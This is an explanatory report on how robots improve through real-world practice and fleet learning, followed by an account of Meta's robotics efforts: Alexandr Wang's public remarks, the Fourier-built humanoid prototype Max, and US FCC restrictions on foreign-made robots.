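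Recovery is therefore very valuable. If a robot noticed a failed step and retried it once, with the same 95% chance of success, it would complete that step 99.75% of the time and the ten-step chore about 98% of the time. But demonstrations contain few recoveries for a robot to copy.

### A practice loop from start to finish

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind Physical Intelligence's announcement. In one experiment, four two-armed robots practised folding T-shirts and shorts, starting from a policy already trained on demonstrations. They made 300 attempts in each round.

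People then judged whether each attempt had succeeded. A single verdict on a long attempt says little about which movements were good, so the researchers turned it into a reward for every step:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the end of a success} \\ -C & \text{at the end of a failure} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

C is a large number. In a successful attempt, the remaining rewards add up to minus the number of steps left, so a fast success scores higher than a slow one.

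Next, the system has to work out which movements deserve the credit. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot that struggles to fit a portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee, into an espresso machine. The insertion fails, but the real mistake was picking up the portafilter at the wrong angle. To find such mistakes, the researchers trained a second model, called a value function, to look at the camera images and predict the total reward still to come. The credit for a stretch of N steps, called its advantage, is

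$$A_t = \sum_{i=t}^{t+N-1} r_i + V_{t+N} - V_t$$

where V is the value function's prediction. Suppose it expects folding to take another 3,000 steps, which is a minute at this robot's speed. If it expects 2,900 after the next 50 steps, the advantage is +50, because the robot made more progress than expected. If the robot bunches up the shirt and the estimate rises to 3,400, the advantage is −450.

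The researchers updated the policy by training it on the good and bad movements together, labelling each movement by whether its advantage was above a threshold. When the robot goes back to work, the software always supplies the positive label to prompt the policy for the better kind of movement. A person then puts out another crumpled garment and the cycle repeats.

The success rate passed 90% after one round. After two rounds, the robots completed 50% more folds an hour than at the start. In a stricter test, where the collar had to face up, the policy succeeded 97% of the time after two rounds of 600 attempts. Operators made no corrections in either experiment.

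Harder tasks did use corrections from operators. In each round of practice at assembling cardboard boxes, the robot made 600 unaided attempts and 360 in which an operator could take over. Output fell after the first round but reached double the original rate after the second. In making espresso and folding varied laundry, practice more than doubled output and roughly halved failures compared with a version trained only up to the demonstration stage.

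### Judging, resetting and exploring

A sensor can detect success in some tasks, but a person has to look at a folded shirt to judge whether it was folded well. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a model to estimate progress instead. Success on four real tasks rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts. But if such a model counts a plate balanced on the edge of the rack as a success, practice will teach the robot to place more plates that way.

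Resetting takes up much of the practice time. In Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), a robot spent two hours learning to plug in an Ethernet cable, but only 15 minutes of that produced robot data. Resets and other overhead took the rest.

Exploration is awkward because a robot has to try something new to improve, and most new movements are worse than the ones it already knows. In the paper on the cable experiment, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, leave the large model unchanged and train a small policy to edit its movements. The small policy looks for the movement a that maximises

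$$Q(x, a) - \beta \left\| a - \tilde{a} \right\|^2$$

where Q estimates future success in situation x, ã is the large model's suggestion and β sets the penalty for departing from it. Removing the penalty hurt performance more than removing any other part of the method.

The robot still learned to keep pressing and wiggle the connector if it caught, a useful trick that no demonstrator had used. Its median time for the insertion was 1.3 seconds, compared with 2.9 for people operating the robot. On a harder task, driving a tiny screw, practice raised success from 20% to 65%. The penalty probably keeps the robot from finding a strategy very different from the one it started with. Amin and colleagues also acknowledge that their robots explored little beyond the policy's own randomness and what operators showed them.

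Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, thinks household tasks are still a good place to practise. He told Patel in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* that a parent might let a child wash dishes unsupervised but would never let one learn to drive that way. Most mistakes with dishes can be corrected, he said, and correcting them is useful experience. He made an exception for tasks where safety is critical.

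Pinto had avoided most of these difficulties a decade earlier by choosing a suitable task. In *Supersizing Self-supervision*, Pinto and Gupta (2015) had a two-armed robot grasp objects from a cluttered table at random points and angles. After each attempt, the robot lifted its gripper 20 centimetres, and a force sensor showed whether it was holding anything. Nobody had to reset the table between attempts, because there was nearly always another object to grasp. People only had to switch the robot on and put objects on the table.

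The robot made about 50,000 grasp attempts over 700 hours. Random grasps worked 8% of the time, but the rate rose to 38% when a neural network trained on the robot's attempts chose the grasps. On objects it had never encountered, the network's predictions of whether a grasp would work were 79.5% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. QT-Opt later collected more than ten times as many attempts. Success is harder to check in most chores than in grasping, though, since a force sensor cannot show, for example, whether a plate is clean.

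### Practising as a fleet

Two experiments in 2026 used fleets of two-armed robots from the Chinese company AgiBot. In *Learning while Deploying*, Yi Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one policy for eight tasks, including restocking grocery shelves and brewing tea. After four hours of practice on 16 robots, its average score was 0.95. On the four longest tasks it scored 0.91, compared with 0.68 for imitation alone and 0.77 for the researchers' version of Physical Intelligence's method. The score for long tasks includes credit for each completed stage, so it is not the share of attempts that fully succeeded. Operators also stepped in during practice, and the policy learned from their corrections.

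In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), the robots practised without corrections. When one failed, software took the last few seconds before the failure and searched the fleet's successful attempts for the ten most similar moments. The policy then trained more heavily on what the successful robots had done in those moments, and never copied the failed movements. When 16 robots packed a phone and its accessories into a box, the success rate was 86.7% with this search and 64.2% without it.

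With 96 robots, the success rate at packing rose from 79.2% before practice to 98.3% after. If the task consists of six independent, equally difficult steps, reliability per step rose from about 96% to 99.7%. Average success across five tasks rose from 81.0% to 97.3%, about 17 percentage points above the rate for people operating the same robots. The researchers tested every policy on two robots that had taken no part in the training, so the policies had not simply adapted to the quirks of particular machines.

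Small fleets did less well. With eight robots, practice made the policy worse at packing phones and assembling a stool, possibly because the fleet had too few successes to match its failures. Before the unaided practice began, human demonstrations alone had given an average success rate of 36.3%, and operators' corrections had raised it to 81.0%. During the practice, people still labelled every attempt and reset every scene.

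The fleet also had advantages over the methods it was compared with. Physical Intelligence's earlier method reached 75.0% at packing, but the researchers ran only one round of it, whereas Amin and colleagues needed two for their boxes. The *RL Token* method used a single robot for practice. The results are good evidence that a large fleet can make a policy reliable at a known task, but they don't show which method would perform best given the same number of robots and the same amount of time.

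Most of these policies specialise in one task. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) presents a general model that performs as well as the company's specialists on a wide range of tasks, so a single policy may be able to combine skills gained through practice.

### What a humanoid adds

All these robots worked with their arms and did not have to balance. Even so, the 96-robot fleet had a fault every 22 minutes on average, and these included joint, battery and sensor failures. The fleet made 9,834 attempts in under eight hours. A humanoid fleet that made as many attempts in a day and fell in only 1% of them would fall almost 100 times.

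Falls would also make it dangerous for people to judge attempts and reset the scene. An operator can reach over a table to put a phone back, but should not stand beside a 40 kg humanoid that is trying out new ways to lean. A humanoid can also fail in more ways. *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026), a dissertation, points out that drift in walking and errors in handling add up over a long task. A robot that stops 5 centimetres from where it should has to reach from a position its demonstrations may not include. To address this, the dissertation proposes applying reinforcement learning to a policy that has already learned the basics.

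The clearest public example of a humanoid learning outside simulation is a robot 56 centimetres tall and weighing 3.4 kg. In *Robot Trains Robot*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) hung it from a robot arm by four elastic ropes. The humanoid walked on a treadmill while the arm followed its movements, caught it when it fell and set it upright again. The arm gradually sank until it bore almost none of the humanoid's weight. The treadmill matched the humanoid's pace, so the treadmill's speed could serve as the reward.

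The robot had already learned to walk in simulation, and 20 minutes of real-world practice doubled its speed. During this practice, the researchers adjusted only a short list of numbers describing the robot's physical properties to the policy. When they tried retraining the whole policy, performance improved at first and then collapsed. In a separate test, the robot learned from scratch in 15 minutes to swing its legs while hanging from the arm, like a child on a swing.

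Neither skill involved handling objects, and the arm could lift only 5 kg, about a tenth of the weight of the Unitree H1 that Xiaolong Wang's group used. Hu and colleagues suggest an industrial arm or a crane for larger robots. No public result appears to show a full-size humanoid learning to walk, balance and use its hands together through real-world practice. The ARI team could achieve part of this by keeping a balance controller trained in simulation and letting only the arms and hands practise, but the controller would then have to keep the robot balanced during any new arm movements.

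Robots may also have to wait longer to practise in homes than elsewhere. Karol Hausman, another co-founder of Physical Intelligence, expects working robots to become the largest source of robot data, because their paid work would more than cover the cost of collecting it. However, in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, he says robots may not be ready to work in homes or in places with privacy or safety concerns. A company that wants its humanoids to learn on the job may have to start them in factories or warehouses, even if its goal is a home robot.

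## February to October 2026: Alexandr Wang on AI for the physical world

Alexandr Wang runs the division ARI joined, so whether Meta pays for years of robot practice depends partly on him. He gave several talks and interviews in 2026, but his only traceable comments on robots are one short post and a passage in a podcast.

### What he said, in date order

At the AI Impact Summit in India on 19 February, Alexandr Wang defined personal superintelligence as "AI that knows you, your goals, your interests" and helps with whatever you are doing (The Singju Post, *Alexandr Wang’s Remarks @ AI Impact Summit (Transcript)*, 2026). It might follow a person's diet, exercise and sleep, or organise an event by contacting venues and sending invitations. He also imagined glasses that translate any language for the wearer. None of the examples he used to explain the idea needed a robot, although Meta had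 had a humanoid team for a year by then.

His most direct statement came on 1 May, when he reposted the news of the ARI deal. He said he was "excited to build physical with" the two founders and their team, according to PYMNTS' *Meta Acquires ARI to Fuel Humanoid Robot Push* (2026). The phrase seems to be missing a noun. He may have meant physical AI in general, or the much more ambitious "physical AGI" that Xiaolong Wang had just named as ARI's mission.

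In his announcement that day, Xiaolong Wang spoke of bringing personal superintelligence into the physical world. This greatly extended the idea, from an assistant that plans and advises to one that can also lift things. But he was a new employee describing his own job, so his statement is weak evidence of how Meta ranked that job among its others.

Alexandr Wang gave his first long interview since joining Meta to the Core Memory podcast, which released it on 13 May. The description of the 83-minute episode, *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck* (2026), covers his quarrel with OpenAI's Sam Altman, Meta's pay packages and its attempt to catch up with rivals, but not robots. SuanNi's summary in *Alexandr Wang on Meta* says he linked advances in AI to robotics and brain-computer interfaces as part of a vision of worldwide abundance. That grouping makes robots sound like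 a distant prospect, but the summary does not quote him on this, so his wording is uncertain.

On 4 June, five weeks after Meta bought ARI, Wang told the Bloomberg Tech conference that health would set Meta's future models apart. Bloomberg's report, carried by The Star as *Meta AI chief sees opportunity in models’ giving health advice*, quotes him calling health "really critical as we scale these models out to billions" but does not mention robots.

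In a talk that the startup investor Y Combinator posted on 29 July, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, described AI as a series of waves, each about ten times larger than the last. A machine-written summary lists the waves in order as self-driving cars, chatbots and coding agents, with new "form factors" to follow. Robots could be one of those, but the summary does not mention them. Because self-driving cars come first, the order does not suggest that physical machines naturally follow chatbots. Wang's own company, Scale AI, had early success selling data for self-driving cars.

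He apparently recorded a conversation with the podcaster David Senra on 5 October, since Senra remarks that it is the fifteenth anniversary of Steve Jobs's death. They mostly discussed Muse, the personal agent Meta had launched in September. In Huxiu's Chinese translation, *Alexandr Wang揭秘Muse诞生内幕* (2026), he says that early in the year the industry thought coding agents were almost the only product that mattered. Meta instead made personal agents one of the top priorities for its models.

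A week later he and Zuckerberg appeared on a podcast hosted by John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026) lists 12 chapters over more than two hours, and no chapter title mentions robots. Robots would most likely come up in the seven-minute chapter "Beyond the smartphone", but the episode's description gives smart glasses as its example of new hardware.

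Wang therefore gave personal agents, health and coding far more public attention than robots, though he discussed coding only as the market in which Meta's rivals were ahead. This is weak evidence about Meta's spending, because executives usually talk about products people can already use, and Bosworth had been the one to speak about humanoids. That same October, The Information reported that Meta was stepping up its work on home robots.

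People have also credited Alexandr Wang with describing a move from AI that thinks and talks to physical AI. No post, transcript or recording of his is known to contain it. The closest traceable statements are the May post, the podcast summary and journalists' own accounts of the deal. Waters, for example, wrote that Meta was expanding its AI work beyond software. Someone may have misattributed a reporter's framing to Wang.

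### How a robot would fit personal superintelligence

Alexandr Wang told Senra that the promise of general AI is to take over much of what people have to do and leave them time for what they want to do. This rationale for personal AI extends easily to robots, because housework is a large part of what people have to do and software can only arrange it. Wang told Collison, for example, that his Muse agent buys obscure teas from farms in Taiwan and Japan. Someone still has to do the physical work of bringing in the parcel, boiling the water and washing the cup.

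A robot could also use what the agent already knows about a household, such as when the family eats or which cup belongs to the youngest child. A robot maker without a personal agent would have to collect this information separately. Wang does not seem to have made this argument, but it is probably the best reason for Meta in particular to combine robots with a personal agent.

### The case for moving from conversation to robots

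Meta has not fully explained why an AI lab should work on robots, but the argument is easy enough to reconstruct. Language models already reason and converse well, but much valuable work is physical. General models help robots, and Meta has the data and computing power to build such models.

The claim about language models is the safest. Goldman (2025) reported in *Meta’s ‘superintelligence’ effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble* that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, doubted that such models would reach human-level intelligence. LeCun thought they lacked lasting memory, the ability to plan and an understanding of the physical world, according to O'Brien (2025) in *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*. Agents that remember their users and carry out long tasks have since weakened his points about memory and planning, but his point about the physical world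 has held up better.

But Meta's success with language also gives it a reason to keep working on language. Witman (2026) reports in *A 44-minute call and a memo* that Muse passed 2.5 million downloads in about two weeks. Meta can send an improved version to every user at once, whereas a better robot policy helps only people who own a robot. Wang told Senra that consumer AI was Meta's most natural opportunity because its apps reach 3.5 billion people a day. That reach would help Meta advertise a humanoid, but not build, deliver or repair one.

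Much valuable work is physical, though the market for machines that do it is still small. Robots, cars and drones together bring Nvidia about $10 billion a year out of roughly $303 billion, or about 3%, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. That figure reflects what customers now spend on Nvidia's products for these machines, and is weak evidence of what they would pay for a robot that could clean a kitchen.

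Fortune (2026) put the commercial problem well in January: robotics companies need machines that work reliably, in large numbers and at a sensible cost. Suppose a home robot costs $20,000, lasts five years and does an hour of chores a day. Each hour costs

$$\frac{20{,}000}{5 \times 365} \approx \$11$$

before electricity and repairs. If the owner has to redo half the work, each useful hour costs about $22, and the owner also spends time checking. A robot could be cheap to build and still cost too much to use because it was unreliable.

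### Do general models help robots?

The evidence here is good but limited. Karol Hausman of Physical Intelligence told Sequoia Capital that robotics has always lacked intelligence more than capable machines. If so, better AI models are what it needs. The experiments with π0.5 and GPT-6 Astra described earlier support him, since web data helped one robot with unfamiliar kinds of objects and a general model can control robots on basic tasks. Meta's *Reimagining Independence* describes how University of Pittsburgh researchers use the company's general vision models, SAM and DINO, in robots that assist people with disabilities. Such models can locate a cup in an image, but they don't solve the problem of picking it up.

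Zuckerberg told Collison that he uses Muse to analyse video of his mixed martial arts practice from cameras in his gym. Muse pulls still frames from the video and gives feedback, for instance that he has too much weight on his back leg. This suggests that a general model can learn about balance without a body. But he complained that the feedback took 30 seconds of a one-minute break. A humanoid's balance controller may correct its posture every 0.02 seconds, 1,500 times as often. Muse might be useful for reviewing a robot's fall afterwards, but at that speed it could not have prevented the fall.

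Fei-Fei Li, who created the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures, thinks the difference goes beyond speed. Her company, World Labs, bought the robot-simulation startup SceniX in July 2026. In StationLM's *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics*, Li, Li and Casado (2026) discuss why robots may need a fundamentally different kind of training from language models. One reason Fei-Fei Li gives is counterfactual reasoning, or working out what would have happened if someone had acted differently. She argues that simulation supports this in a way real-world data cannot.

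Suppose a robot must choose between gripping a wet glass by the rim and by the base. It needs to estimate

$$R\big(f(s, a_{\text{rim}})\big) - R\big(f(s, a_{\text{base}})\big)$$

where s is the starting situation, f gives the result of each grip and R scores that result. A recording supplies only one of the two terms, because the person picked up the glass one way. A simulator can return to exactly the same start and try the other. Text and video contain many similar situations, so a large model can sometimes guess the missing term, but small differences in friction may decide whether the glass falls.

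Li has a commercial interest in simulation, and her argument does not rule out language models. A robot could use one to interpret an instruction and a simulator-trained policy to carry it out. The ARI team's likely task, connecting a large model to a whole-body controller, fits that arrangement. That work would be a poor bet only if Meta expected a better chatbot alone to make a better robot.

### Has Meta the data and the computing power?

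Meta has the computing power. Witman puts its expected capital spending for 2026 at $130 billion to $145 billion, almost double the $72.2 billion it spent in 2025. But robotics has to compete for this money with everything else Meta does, and Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, had warned Wang that failure of the new model for its main AI products would be "very, very bad in financial terms". That pressure makes it harder to reserve computers for an experiment that might take years.

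Meta's advantage in data is less certain. Collison asked whether the company's store of images and video helped it train models that understand pictures, and Zuckerberg said it was "very helpful". That is plausible for a model that comments on a fight. A robot's policy also needs data on forces and joint movements, and Hausman told Sequoia Capital that his company has to create its own data on robot actions. Meta's glasses could help fill the gap, but the problems of consent and robot data discussed earlier would still apply.

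Meta had also begun work on models of the physical world before Alexandr Wang arrived. According to PYMNTS, it introduced one in June 2025 to help robots and other agents predict how the world will respond to their actions. But LeCun, the company's best-known advocate of that approach, left early in 2026. He has since raised $1.03 billion for Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, according to TBPN's *It’s a Gongworthy Day*, to build AI that learns from physical and visual reality as well as language. ARI brought Meta robotics expertise soon after the company had lost some of its expertise in learning from the physical world.

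### How long it might take

Even if all of this is right, Meta could be years too early. Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence gave the Dwarkesh Podcast a median estimate of 2030 for robots that can run a household by themselves. He said the timing was hard to predict because it depended on "figuring out a few question marks" in research, according to the transcript in StationLM's *Dwarkesh Podcast*. Levine also runs a company that would benefit if these robots arrived early.

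Alexandr Wang told Senra that the Muse team built a prototype in one or two weeks and then spent seven months making it reliable. They listed over 100 abilities that a good personal agent needs and set a minimum standard for each. Many versions met about 80 of the standards and failed the other 20, so the team kept working.

The same method would be much slower for a robot. Trying 100 chores 100 times each, at two minutes a try, would take one robot about 333 hours, or two weeks of nonstop work. The team would have to repeat this for each new version, and somebody would have to clear up after every failure. A fleet could shorten the wait, and simulation could weed out bad versions early, but the team would still have to test the final version in a real kitchen.

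### Does general intelligence need a body?

The Rundown AI gave a more ambitious reason for the ARI deal, writing that many AI researchers believe artificial general intelligence requires training through physical interaction. This claim is different from the case for robots, and accounts that merge the two make Meta's purchase sound more philosophical than it needed to be.

A company can want AI in robots because people will pay to have their kitchens cleaned, whether or not the work makes the AI smarter. General intelligence could also need a body even if home robots are a bad business. A robot arm in a laboratory might provide all the physical experience an AI needs, without anyone selling a humanoid.

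Xiaolong Wang uses "physical AGI" to name a goal for robots, which does not commit him to the view that all general intelligence needs a body. Alexandr Wang does not seem to have endorsed that view either, and his plans suggest he doubts it. SuanNi summarises one of his principles for MSL as making every decision as if superintelligence were imminent, yet household robots still look years away. If he thought superintelligence depended on a body, he would presumably have given robots a more central place in the lab's plans.

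The best argument for giving AI a body is that a learner can test causes by acting. A child who wonders whether a cup will slide can push it, but a model trained on recordings has only examples of what other people chose to do. Words like "slippery" may also mean less to a system that has never held anything.

However, people born unable to move their limbs can reason as well as anyone. Because they do have senses, this is stronger evidence against a need for movement than against a need for physical experience. An AI can also run experiments without a body, either in a simulator or by asking a person to push the cup. LeCun thinks that language is too narrow a source, but that a system could learn about the physical world from video without arms or legs.

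Collison raised a similar issue when he asked how Muse could judge a fighter's balance. It might have learned from many pictures of good and bad posture, or it might have learned the concept of balance from text. Zuckerberg answered that Meta had trained its models on a lot of visual data. That may explain where the skill came from, but it doesn't show how well Muse understands balance. Asking Muse about a fighter carrying an unfamiliar load would be a harder test, because remembered pictures would help less.

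Most robot experiments have tested whether general knowledge helps robots, which does not settle the question. Removing web data from π0.5's training, for example, showed that such knowledge helps. To support the claim about bodies, researchers would need to show that robot experience improves a model at work unrelated to robots, such as planning a project or explaining a scientific result. They would also have to give a comparison model the same amount of extra training on video or simulation. If that model improved just as much, the gain would be due to the extra data rather than the body.

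## May to December 2026: the Fourier prototype and what is known of ARI's part

On 31 October 2026, The Information reported that Meta had built a humanoid robot with Fourier, a robot maker in Shanghai, and was working on a second version. The story relied on unnamed people familiar with the project. Reuters could not immediately verify it, according to AsiaOne's *Meta builds humanoid robot with Chinese startup Fourier, The Information says* (2026).

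### Max and Max 2

Meta's staff call the first robot Max. TechNode's *Meta reportedly builds humanoid robot prototype with China’s Fourier* (2026) reports that it is about five feet (152 centimetres) tall and that Meta and Fourier built it in three months. TechRadar's *Meta's rumored humanoid robot is another AI services Trojan horse* gives a height of 4.5 feet (137 centimetres) and a weight of 106 pounds. The weight matches the 48 kg in Hintze's *Meta bringt seine KI auf zwei Beine*. All three articles retell The Information's story, so the difference in height is probably due to rounding or error.

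Max's face is a screen that mimics human expressions. It has speakers in its chest and five-fingered hands that can pick up small objects. Its computer is Nvidia's Jetson Thor, which is designed to go inside robots, so Meta probably wants at least some of the control software to run on the robot itself. The G1 in *MotionWAM*, by contrast, depended on a separate workstation.

Chen (2026) credits Max with housework in the headline *Meta reportedly built a humanoid robot prototype that can do household chores*, but there is no public list of chores it has completed and there are no public success rates. It is also unclear whether a person was steering the robot when it picked things up.

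Liu and Tao (2026) report in *Meta’s reported humanoid robot tie-up with Fourier spotlights China-US robotics complementarity* that work on Max 2 began in September. The plans include a redesigned torso, more capable hands, a projector, and more sensors so that the robot can cope with stairs. Stairs are hard for a home robot because a foot that lands a few centimetres short can slip off the edge, and a laundry basket in the robot's arms may block its head camera's view of its feet.

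Max may be built largely from parts Fourier already had, which would help explain how the companies finished it in three months. Hintze writes that it uses Fourier's hardware. But Max does not seem to be a renamed GR-3, Fourier's best-known current model. EconoTimes' *The Information Reports Meta Built a Humanoid Prototype With Fourier* (2026) lists the GR-3 at 165 cm and 71 kg, so Max is shorter and about 23 kg lighter.

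Li-Chen Miller, now a vice president in charge of robotics products, worked at the Shanghai factory for nearly two months, according to Liu and Tao, and other members of the robotics team travelled to China. Digital Watch's *Meta pushes deeper into robotics with key hardware move* reports that Marc Whitten was leading the robotics group when Miller joined it in 2025. The reports on Max do not make clear whether he still leads it.

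Meta has set no launch date. According to *Meta teste un robot* (Olivier, 2026), the company describes the work as internal research and does not plan to sell the robots. In that response, Meta seems to accept that the robots exist but doesn't confirm the details. Fourier told the Global Times, the Chinese state newspaper for which Liu and Tao write, only that it would share any updates through official channels.

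Meta's job advertisements give the story some independent support. Liu and Tao found that Meta had sought an engineer in Shanghai in September to work with robotics suppliers. In October it advertised for a product design engineer in Shenzhen to work for Meta Robotics Studio on products from early design to mass production. Neither advertisement shows that Fourier is the supplier. But Meta would have little reason to fill the Shenzhen job if it had no interest in manufacturing, so "no plan to sell these machines" may apply only to the prototypes.

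### A robot for homes and software for other makers

According to Hintze, Andrew Bosworth has told colleagues that humanoids could be a body for Muse, Meta's personal agent. TechRadar quotes The Information as calling this "a physical embodiment of Muse". Pal (2026), in *Meta is already working on its second-gen humanoid robot*, also says Meta is exploring ways to bring Muse into homes, though a household launch is still far off. Bosworth made much the same argument about Llama in his February 2025 memo, so the main change is from Llama to Muse.

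Muse could make a robot easier to instruct because it might already have information about the owner, such as which cup is theirs and when they drink tea. The robot would still need a policy to pick up the cup and a fast controller to keep its balance. No public source describes either for Max.

Meta had planned to supply other robot makers, and home robots were part of that plan from the start, as Quartz's *Meta wants its AI to power robots that can do your chores* reported in 2025. With Max, Meta now has a prototype. TechNode reports that the prototypes are meant to support a future consumer robot, which is a firmer commitment than Bosworth made in 2025, when he said he didn't care about being the manufacturer.

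The two plans could help each other if Max became a reference design, a complete working example that other companies can copy or adapt. Nvidia already has one for humanoids. In June 2026 Unitree announced the H2 Plus, which combines a Unitree body with Nvidia's robot development platform. Max could similarly provide a working example of the "specs" Bosworth wanted robot makers to meet. A manufacturer could see where the cameras go and how quickly the joints must respond, and test its own robot against one known to work with Meta's software.

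Meta's own robots could also supply data. Each one can record what it senses, what it is told to do and what happens, on a body whose dimensions Meta knows exactly. The recordings would be most useful for Max and less useful for robots with longer arms or different hands. A few prototypes would not be enough for the fleet learning described earlier, since even eight robots were too few for some tasks.

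The plans would conflict if Meta sold a home robot that competed with its customers' robots. A manufacturer might worry that Meta would keep the best features for its own robot, or use data from the manufacturer's robots to improve its own. This problem is manageable, since Google sells Pixel phones while licensing Android to rival makers. But Android was already popular when Google began selling Pixels, and Meta has not yet announced any robot maker that uses its software.

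Lance Ulanoff argues in TechRadar that companies want robots in homes mainly to get people using their AI services and so justify hundreds of billions of dollars in spending. His opinion is a plausible explanation of Meta's interest. If the money comes from Muse, Meta can earn it no matter who makes the robot. Licensing would also let other companies pay for the factories, which may appeal to Meta more now than it did in 2025. EconoTimes reported that Meta's free cash flow was minus $2.12 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

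### The problem with a Chinese partner

Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute told Liu and Tao that Fourier has experience of mass production and much lower costs than American firms. A Chinese state newspaper has an interest in printing that view, but shipment figures also suggest that Meta had few American suppliers to choose from. About 15,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025, according to the Associated Press report *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026), carried by ABC News. Unitree and AgiBot, both Chinese, each shipped more than 5,000, while Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred or fewer.

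A Chinese-made robot would be difficult to sell in the United States. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, added foreign-made mobile robots to its Covered List of equipment that it considers a security risk. Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before anyone can import or sell them in the country, and new models on the list generally can't get it. The rule applies to robots made in any foreign country, according to the FCC's fact sheet (2026), so Meta could not avoid it by moving production from Shanghai to, say, South Korea.

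The rule covers robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds, move along the ground, sense their surroundings and can connect to a network, among other conditions listed in the law firm Wiley's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026). Max almost certainly meets these conditions. A robot with its network connection removed would fall outside the definition, but would probably also lose access to Muse.

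Final assembly in the United States might not be enough to make Max American. The FCC counts a robot as foreign-produced unless it qualifies as a "domestic end product" under federal purchasing rules, which depend largely on

$$\text{US share} = \frac{\text{cost of US-made components}}{\text{cost of all components}}$$

If $15,000 of a robot's $20,000 in components came from China, the US share would be at most 25%, and the rules require well over half. Meta would have to replace many of the motors, gears and hands as well as build a factory, and would lose some of the savings that made Fourier attractive.

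Meta could instead apply for a conditional approval. For robots, only the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, can grant one, and the applicant must disclose its supply chain and submit a plan for manufacturing in the United States. In October, Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* reported the first waiver for robots. TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* describes what is apparently the same waiver, granted to Intel for foreign-made factory robots. Officials may be more cautious about a camera-equipped robot that walks around people's bedrooms.

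The rule is much less of an obstacle to research. According to Wiley, existing exceptions may let companies import up to 4,000 unauthorised robots for research and development. That is far more than Meta is likely to need for prototypes. But the FCC has proposed cutting the limit to 40, which would rule out importing a fleet as large as the 96 robots that practised packing phones. Meta could still run a larger fleet in China, but the robots would then be far from its American researchers and from American kitchens.

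Models that the FCC authorised before 28 July can stay on sale, but their makers can't change the hardware without a further waiver. There is no evidence that Max was authorised in time, and even if it was, the new torso and hands of Max 2 would need fresh permission. Meta started on Max 2 at least a month after the rule took effect, so it evidently thought the partnership was worth continuing. It may be using Fourier to learn quickly and planning to make the eventual product elsewhere. It may also expect the rules to change or be considering customers outside the United States.

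The security concern is reasonable. The FCC cites a government finding that foreign-made robots could collect data for surveillance or let someone take control of them remotely. Meta can write the software on Max's main computer, but if Fourier also supplies the small programs that run each motor, Meta would need to inspect those too. A compromised 48 kg robot could injure someone as well as spy on a family. These are general risks, and no one has reported such a fault in Max or any other Fourier robot.

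The FCC does not appear to have ruled on Max itself. The Information lists it among its story's subjects, and Hintze mentions the ban as part of the wider concern about working with Fourier, but neither reports that Meta has applied for approval.

### No public link between ARI and Max

No known source connects the ARI team to Max or Max 2. TechNode, Hintze, EconoTimes, and Liu and Tao describe the prototype without mentioning ARI, Lerrel Pinto or Xiaolong Wang. The Information lists Bosworth, Fourier, Muse and Tesla's Optimus among the subjects of its story, but not ARI or MSL.

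Meta bought ARI to work with the Studio on the kind of software Max needs to move its arms and keep its balance, but Max's software could have come from several other places. Fourier has controllers for its own humanoids, and the Studio was probably writing some before ARI arrived. The researchers could also have used a ready-made balance controller such as SONIC, or a person could have operated the arms. Even if MSL contributed, its contribution may not have come from ARI, since Digital Watch described the robotics group as working with MSL on a world model months before the deal.

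If Meta finished Max before it started Max 2 in September, the three-month build began by the end of June. Given these dates, ARI's staff could have been at Meta for the whole build, or they could have arrived after the companies finished it.

Max's five-fingered hands are another weak clue to ARI's part. The founders planned to learn from recordings of people, and five-fingered hands suit that plan better than the simpler, two-thumbed hand Bosworth had wanted. But Fourier may have used them only because it had them available.

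No paper, model or robot demonstration published since the sale appears to be identifiable as the ARI team's work at Meta. The latest known paper from either founder, *Human-Robot Copilot*, came out in April, before Meta bought the company. Meta's July post on assistive robots, *Reimagining Independence*, covers only Meta's vision models, so it is not evidence of ARI's work either.

Little is known about the team's staff either. There are no known reports of either founder leaving. MSL was advertising for robotics researchers in May, but those jobs could have been on another team.

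A new paper co-written by a founder might not describe work for Meta. Both founders come from universities, where students often finish projects months after a professor has taken another job. *GMT*, for example, appeared a month after Xiaolong Wang co-founded ARI, and much of the research must have been done before then. A paper would be better evidence of work for Meta if it listed Meta as the authors' employer or used a Meta robot.

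The lack of publications is only weak evidence that the team has achieved little. ARI published almost nothing about its software as an independent company, and seven months is a short time to join a large organisation, train new models and test them on a humanoid. Meta would also have a commercial reason to keep quiet if the team were working on Max.
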